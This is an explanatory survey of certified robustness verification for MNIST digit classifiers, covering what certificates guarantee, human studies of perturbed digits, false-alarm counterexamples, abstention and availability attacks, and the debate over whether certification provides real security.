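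MNIST results also form an unusually long record. Researchers have used the same 10,000 test images and the same radius of 0.1 since 2017, and the best certified accuracy has risen by almost three percentage points in that time. The competition, by contrast, uses a different set of benchmarks each year. It is sensible to use MNIST to check a method and explain its behaviour, and a harder dataset to support any claim that the method improves on earlier work.

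### What a report should state

For the example of 100 images, "88% certified accuracy" leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to compare it with another result. A complete report gives:

- **The perturbation set:** the norm, the radius in pixel values from 0 to 1, and whether pixels stay within that range.
- **The images:** how many there were and how the researchers chose them, for example "the first 100 test images" or "all 10,000".
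- **All four counts:** misclassified, refuted, proved and undecided. With these, a reader can calculate the certified accuracy, the upper limit and the version that leaves out misclassified images.
- **The network:** its architecture and training method, the radius used in training, and preferably a file with the weights.
- **The verifier:** its version and settings, the time limit per image, the hardware and the numerical precision.
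- **The variation between runs:** the number of seeds, with the mean and standard deviation, or a plain statement that there was only one run.
- **The choice of settings:** whether the researchers tuned the training on the test images or on a separate set.
- **The sampling error:** a confidence interval, above all when the sample has only 100 images.
- **More than one radius:** if possible, a curve or the critical radii, since two networks can change places between one radius and the next.

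## What a certificate does and does not guarantee

A certificate for an MNIST digit proves one statement about a network f, an image x and a perturbation set S(x):

f gives x' the same label as x, for every x' in S(x).

The proof applies to one network with one fixed set of weights. Retraining the network, storing its weights with fewer bits or adding a step that sharpens the input image produces a different function, which needs a new proof. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic unless the verifier allows for rounding. It covers one image and one set around it, so it does not show that the network is robust around any other test image.

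A certificate does not guarantee that the network's label is correct. To compute certified accuracy, researchers also check the network's label for x against the dataset's label. They assume that the dataset's label for x is also right for every other image in S(x), which is false for some digits at the usual L∞ radius of 0.3.

### Digits that change while the label stays the same

Two papers tested the assumption by altering digits until people read them differently. The first was *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and four colleagues. The same researchers, with Florian Tramèr as first author, extended the work a year later in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

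Their automatic method changes one digit into another without using the network. To change a 1, for example, it takes training images of another digit, such as a 7 or a 4, and rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them to find the version closest to the 1. It then moves every pixel of the 1 towards that version, by at most ε. A second method changes a few pixels by any amount. It finds the pixels that differ most between the two images, groups them into clusters and keeps only the clusters needed to change the digit. Its successful examples changed about 26 pixels on average. One of the researchers also edited 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

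Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. All the raters gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered test images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| Change | Digits that people read differently |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, any amount, automatic | 55% |
| L∞ radius 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ radius 0.4, automatic | 37% |
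| L∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

For the automatic changes at radius 0.3, Jacobsen and colleagues give a figure of 21% in a table, but they write in the text that people agreed on a new digit in only 14 cases out of 100. The higher figure probably includes digits for which the most common answer changed without a clear consensus.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from its certificates, but agreed with the human readers on only 63%. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The certificates were all valid, but the network kept its original label on images that had become different digits.

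Such errors must also occur at radius 0.3, where the best network has a certified accuracy of 94%. If at least 14% of test images can be changed within that radius so that people read a different digit, then at least 8% of test images are both certified and changeable in this way. For each of those, the certificate proves that the network misreads some image in the set. The human study was small, so the true share could be a few points lower or a good deal higher.

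Rounding pixels makes MNIST easy to certify, but it can also remove changes that alter the digit. Suppose a network turns every pixel below 0.5 black before it classifies the image. An adversary can add strokes at a brightness of 0.3 that make a 1 look like a faint 4, but the network will erase them and classify the image as it did the original 1. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because the test set contains no such faint 4s.

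Robust training seems to make the problem worse. On the 21 automatic examples at radius 0.3 that people read differently, an ordinary network's labels matched people's on a third, and those of a network trained against L∞ attacks matched on none. That comparison alone is weak, because the ordinary network in the 2019 paper also matched on none. Tramèr and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network's labels matched people's on the altered digits. Adding small rotations and shifts during training helped, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary one.

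### Is a smaller radius the answer?

Let ε*(x) be the smallest change to x that makes people read another digit. A certificate at a radius ε above ε*(x) proves that the network is wrong somewhere in the set. Keeping ε below ε*(x) avoids this problem. A radius of 0.1 may well be small enough for most digits, although the human studies tested only 0.3 and 0.4.

If the radius is small, the network may still change its label in response to harmless changes just outside the set. No single radius suits every digit either, since some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. A better measure of distance would place every image that people read as a 3 closer to a given 3 than any image they read as something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying digits perfectly, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the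 nearest labelled example.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) give the best defence of simple distances in *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, where ℓₚ stands for the family of distances that includes L1, L2 and L∞. They agree that these distances don't capture similarity in general. The alternative is to have a second neural network judge whether two images look alike, but an adversary could fool both networks at once, making the certificate worthless. Mangal and colleagues regard robustness to small ℓₚ changes as a minimum requirement.

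They also prove that, under two conditions, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's accuracy under every attack of size ε, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Original images with different true labels must be at least 2ε apart, and no change of size ε may alter the true label of an original image. On MNIST, the human results show that the second condition fails for some digits at ε = 0.3, so the theorem doesn't apply there. That condition is much more plausible at 0.1.

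### Counterexamples that a person would accept

Conversely, a verifier reports a counterexample when the label changes, even if the new label is reasonable. A sloppy 0 with a tail might pass for a 6 before anyone alters it, so a network that switches from 0 to 6 after a tiny change has hardly made a mistake.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often a counterexample is a false alarm, meaning that a human reader would accept the network's label for it. They ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 random MNIST images for each of three ordinarily trained networks, at radii 0.03 and 0.05. They used nine other networks in place of human readers and counted a label as acceptable if at least three of the nine agreed with it. By this measure, 190 of the 3,320 counterexamples (5.7%) were false alarms.

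The researchers then checked one network's counterexamples at radius 0.03 by hand. The nine stand-in networks had marked 48 of its 695 counterexamples as false alarms. The researchers disagreed with 13 of those and found another 44 that the stand-in networks had missed. That makes 79 false alarms, or 11.4%, though the paper prints 12.86%, which doesn't match its own counts. The stand-in networks therefore missed more than half of the false alarms, so the 5.7% figure is probably too low.

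A verifier can also check a weaker property. If the nine networks' outputs suggest that the original image could be a 4 or a 9, the verifier searches only for a counterexample with some other label. For the same network and radius, this reduced the false alarms to 3.2% of the counterexamples, but the number of images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307. Most images that had a counterexample with an allowed label also had one with a disallowed label, so ambiguous digits explain very little of this network's poor robustness.

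### Images that nobody has verified

Each certificate is a proof about one test image. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that are certified, only estimates how the network will do on new images and proves nothing about any particular one. The estimate holds, within sampling error, for digits that come from the same source as the test set. It may not hold for digits from another country, where people may write 1 and 7 differently, or from a scanner with poor contrast.

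A system that needs a guarantee for a new image has to run the verifier on that image. Mangal and colleagues call this inference-time certification. The system receives an image r, which someone may have altered by at most ε from an unknown original x. As in the screening described earlier, the verifier checks the ball of radius ε around r, which must contain x. If the network gives one label throughout that ball, it gives x the same label. If the check fails, the system abstains and passes the image to a fallback, such as a human reader.

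Any answer the system returns is the one the network would have given for the original image, so it can be wrong only if the network misclassifies the original. The interval-trained network with the best certified accuracy at radius 0.3 classifies 98.52% of unaltered test images correctly. On digits like those in the test set, an attack of size 0.3 could therefore make the system return wrong answers for at most the remaining 1.48%.

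The argument requires the sets to be symmetric, meaning that if r is in the set around x, then x is in the set around r. This holds for L∞ and L2 balls, and for a patch in a known position. Rotation may break the symmetry, because rotating an image by 10° and back blurs it slightly through interpolation. The original may then lie just outside the set of rotations of the received image, so the verifier would need a slightly larger set.

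The check also has to be fast, since it runs on every input. Mangal and colleagues therefore think certification is useful mainly for networks trained to be certifiable, because bounds that are quick to compute can verify them.

### What abstaining costs

A system that always abstains never gives a wrong answer, but it is useless. *Playing it Safe* (2019) therefore penalises a classifier for abstaining on unaltered images but not on attacked ones. The network above would abstain on 4.52% of the unaltered test digits despite reading them correctly, because that is the gap between its clean and certified accuracy.

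The system can abstain far more often under attack. Suppose it certifies at radius 0.1 and the nearest counterexample to an image of a 7 is at distance 0.15. The original image passes the check. If an adversary moves it 0.1 towards the counterexample, the new image is only 0.05 from the counterexample, so it fails the check and the system abstains. To guarantee an answer under every attack of size ε, the network has to be robust around the original at radius 2ε, which is 0.2 here.

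At radius 0.3, an adversary can turn most MNIST digits into legible images that no sound verifier can certify, whatever the network. Every network gives some label to a uniform mid-grey image, say 8. The adversary can take a 3 and move each pixel halfway to mid-grey, so that black becomes 0.25 and white becomes 0.75. No pixel moves by more than 0.25, and the faded 3 is still easy to read. But the ball of radius 0.3 around the faded image contains both the original 3 and the mid-grey image, which the network labels differently, so no sound verifier can certify it. This works for every digit that the network doesn't read as an 8, and the adversary doesn't need to know anything about the network. At radius 0.1, there is no such universal attack.

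*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) warns about this weakness in general. An adversary who can't cause a wrong answer can still trigger the fallback. If the fallback is a person, that person may have to read thousands of digits that the classifier would otherwise have handled. A system that certifies its inputs therefore needs a fallback that can process large numbers of rejected images.

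A certified prediction does not guarantee that nobody manipulated the input, although the same paper states that it does. An adversary may have altered the image without changing its label, or may have altered it by more than the certified radius. In the example of the 7, an adversary who moves the image by 0.3 instead of 0.1 may push it 0.15 past the boundary, far enough into another digit's region to be certified at 0.1. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make models secure, states this as a theorem: a certificate can belong to a correct or an incorrect label, so its existence doesn't show whether the image was attacked. The paper's extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label, and so passes every robustness check even though it can't read digits.

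### Changes outside the set

A certificate for one perturbation set covers another set only where the two overlap. Cullen and colleagues give a general formula for converting radii between norms, which includes the earlier conversion between L2 and L∞ as a special case. By this formula, an L∞ certificate at 0.3 guarantees an L1 radius of only 0.3, which is too small to cover turning one black pixel white.

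The formula shows where the guarantee ends, but the network may not start to fail there. Finding where it fails requires attacking it. In the MNIST experiments described earlier, networks trained against L∞ attacks remained vulnerable to L2 changes and to small shifts. Those networks had no certified training, so the results apply to certified networks only by analogy. But there is no reason to expect certified training at the same radius to do better on shifts, because its loss doesn't include them.

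Mangal and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite work in which better ℓₚ robustness also improved robustness to other changes, and point out that methods for ℓₚ balls are the basis for certifying other sets, such as the ranges of angles that geometric verifiers use. That is a good reason to keep developing the methods, but it doesn't extend any L∞ certificate to rotations.

If a network is certified separately on several sets of images, such as rotated and noisy versions of the same digit, it is robust on every image in those sets. The certificates do not cover images that combine the changes. A 3 rotated by 5° and then given noise of size 0.1 is in neither the set of rotated digits nor the L∞ ball around the original. Covering it requires a set that allows both changes at once, which is larger and harder to verify.

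### The dispute over security

An attacker need not stay within any of these sets. Someone who wants a machine to read a 1 on a cheque as a 7 can add a pen stroke. Outside MNIST, Mangal and colleagues list attacks with specially printed glasses and T-shirts that defeated face recognition, and stickers that made a classifier read stop signs as speed limits. None of these attackers had to keep every pixel within ε of an original. Other attacks don't alter the input at all, such as tampering with the training data to plant a hidden trigger, or copying a private model by querying it.

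The classifier is also only one part of a system. A cheque reader has to find the amount, separate it into digits, centre each one and combine the results. If it cuts a 10 in the wrong place, the amount would be wrong even if every digit it passes to the network had a certificate.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certification may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other protections. They also argue that certificates can help an attacker, because someone who can see an image's certified radius can start searching outside it. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That helps against outsiders, but an attacker who has the weights can compute the certificates.

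The same paper answers two objections. The first is that a partial guarantee is better than none. The paper accepts this but cautions that false confidence could cancel the benefit. The second is that the research is meant for specialists, who understand its limits. The paper replies that the results also reach people who may not. It asks researchers to compare the drawbacks of different certification methods more carefully, test on more varied data and explain what a given radius means. A radius of 2, for example, could cover every image in one dataset but only a single image in another.

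The strongest arguments on the other side are in a paper Mangal and colleagues wrote two years earlier. They argue that a certificate ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks that break them, at least for the attacks it covers. They also cite studies of camera-based control systems in which a more accurate vision network led to stronger safety proofs for the whole system. The networks in those studies tended to be more accurate on the images where they were robust, so local robustness could be useful as one step in a larger safety argument.

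The two groups agree on the mathematics, and much of the dispute is about whether the limit on the attacker is realistic. Cullen and colleagues go too far when they say that only a missing certificate gives reliable information. If alterations really can't exceed ε, certifying the received image limits wrong answers to the network's ordinary error rate. The limit is most realistic when there is no attacker. If a scanner's noise never changes a pixel by more than five grey levels, a radius of 0.02 covers it. No small radius is a realistic limit on a forger with a pen, so a certificate offers little protection in that case.

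### Proof-based safety for advanced AI

Some researchers want to use proofs to make much more capable AI systems safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. Like researchers in robustness verification, they argue that testing can miss failures that a determined adversary would find. They cite neural-network verification only briefly, as related work that supplies algorithms, and base no claim on results for digits. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify, and that proofs which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers don't apply to real models. Both objections have weakened for local robustness. *LipNeXt*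 (2026) extends Lipschitz certificates to networks with a billion parameters, and Murray's certifier accounts for rounding errors. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that after proving something about a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Progress on local robustness doesn't help with that, because local robustness concerns only pixels and labels and needs no model of the world.
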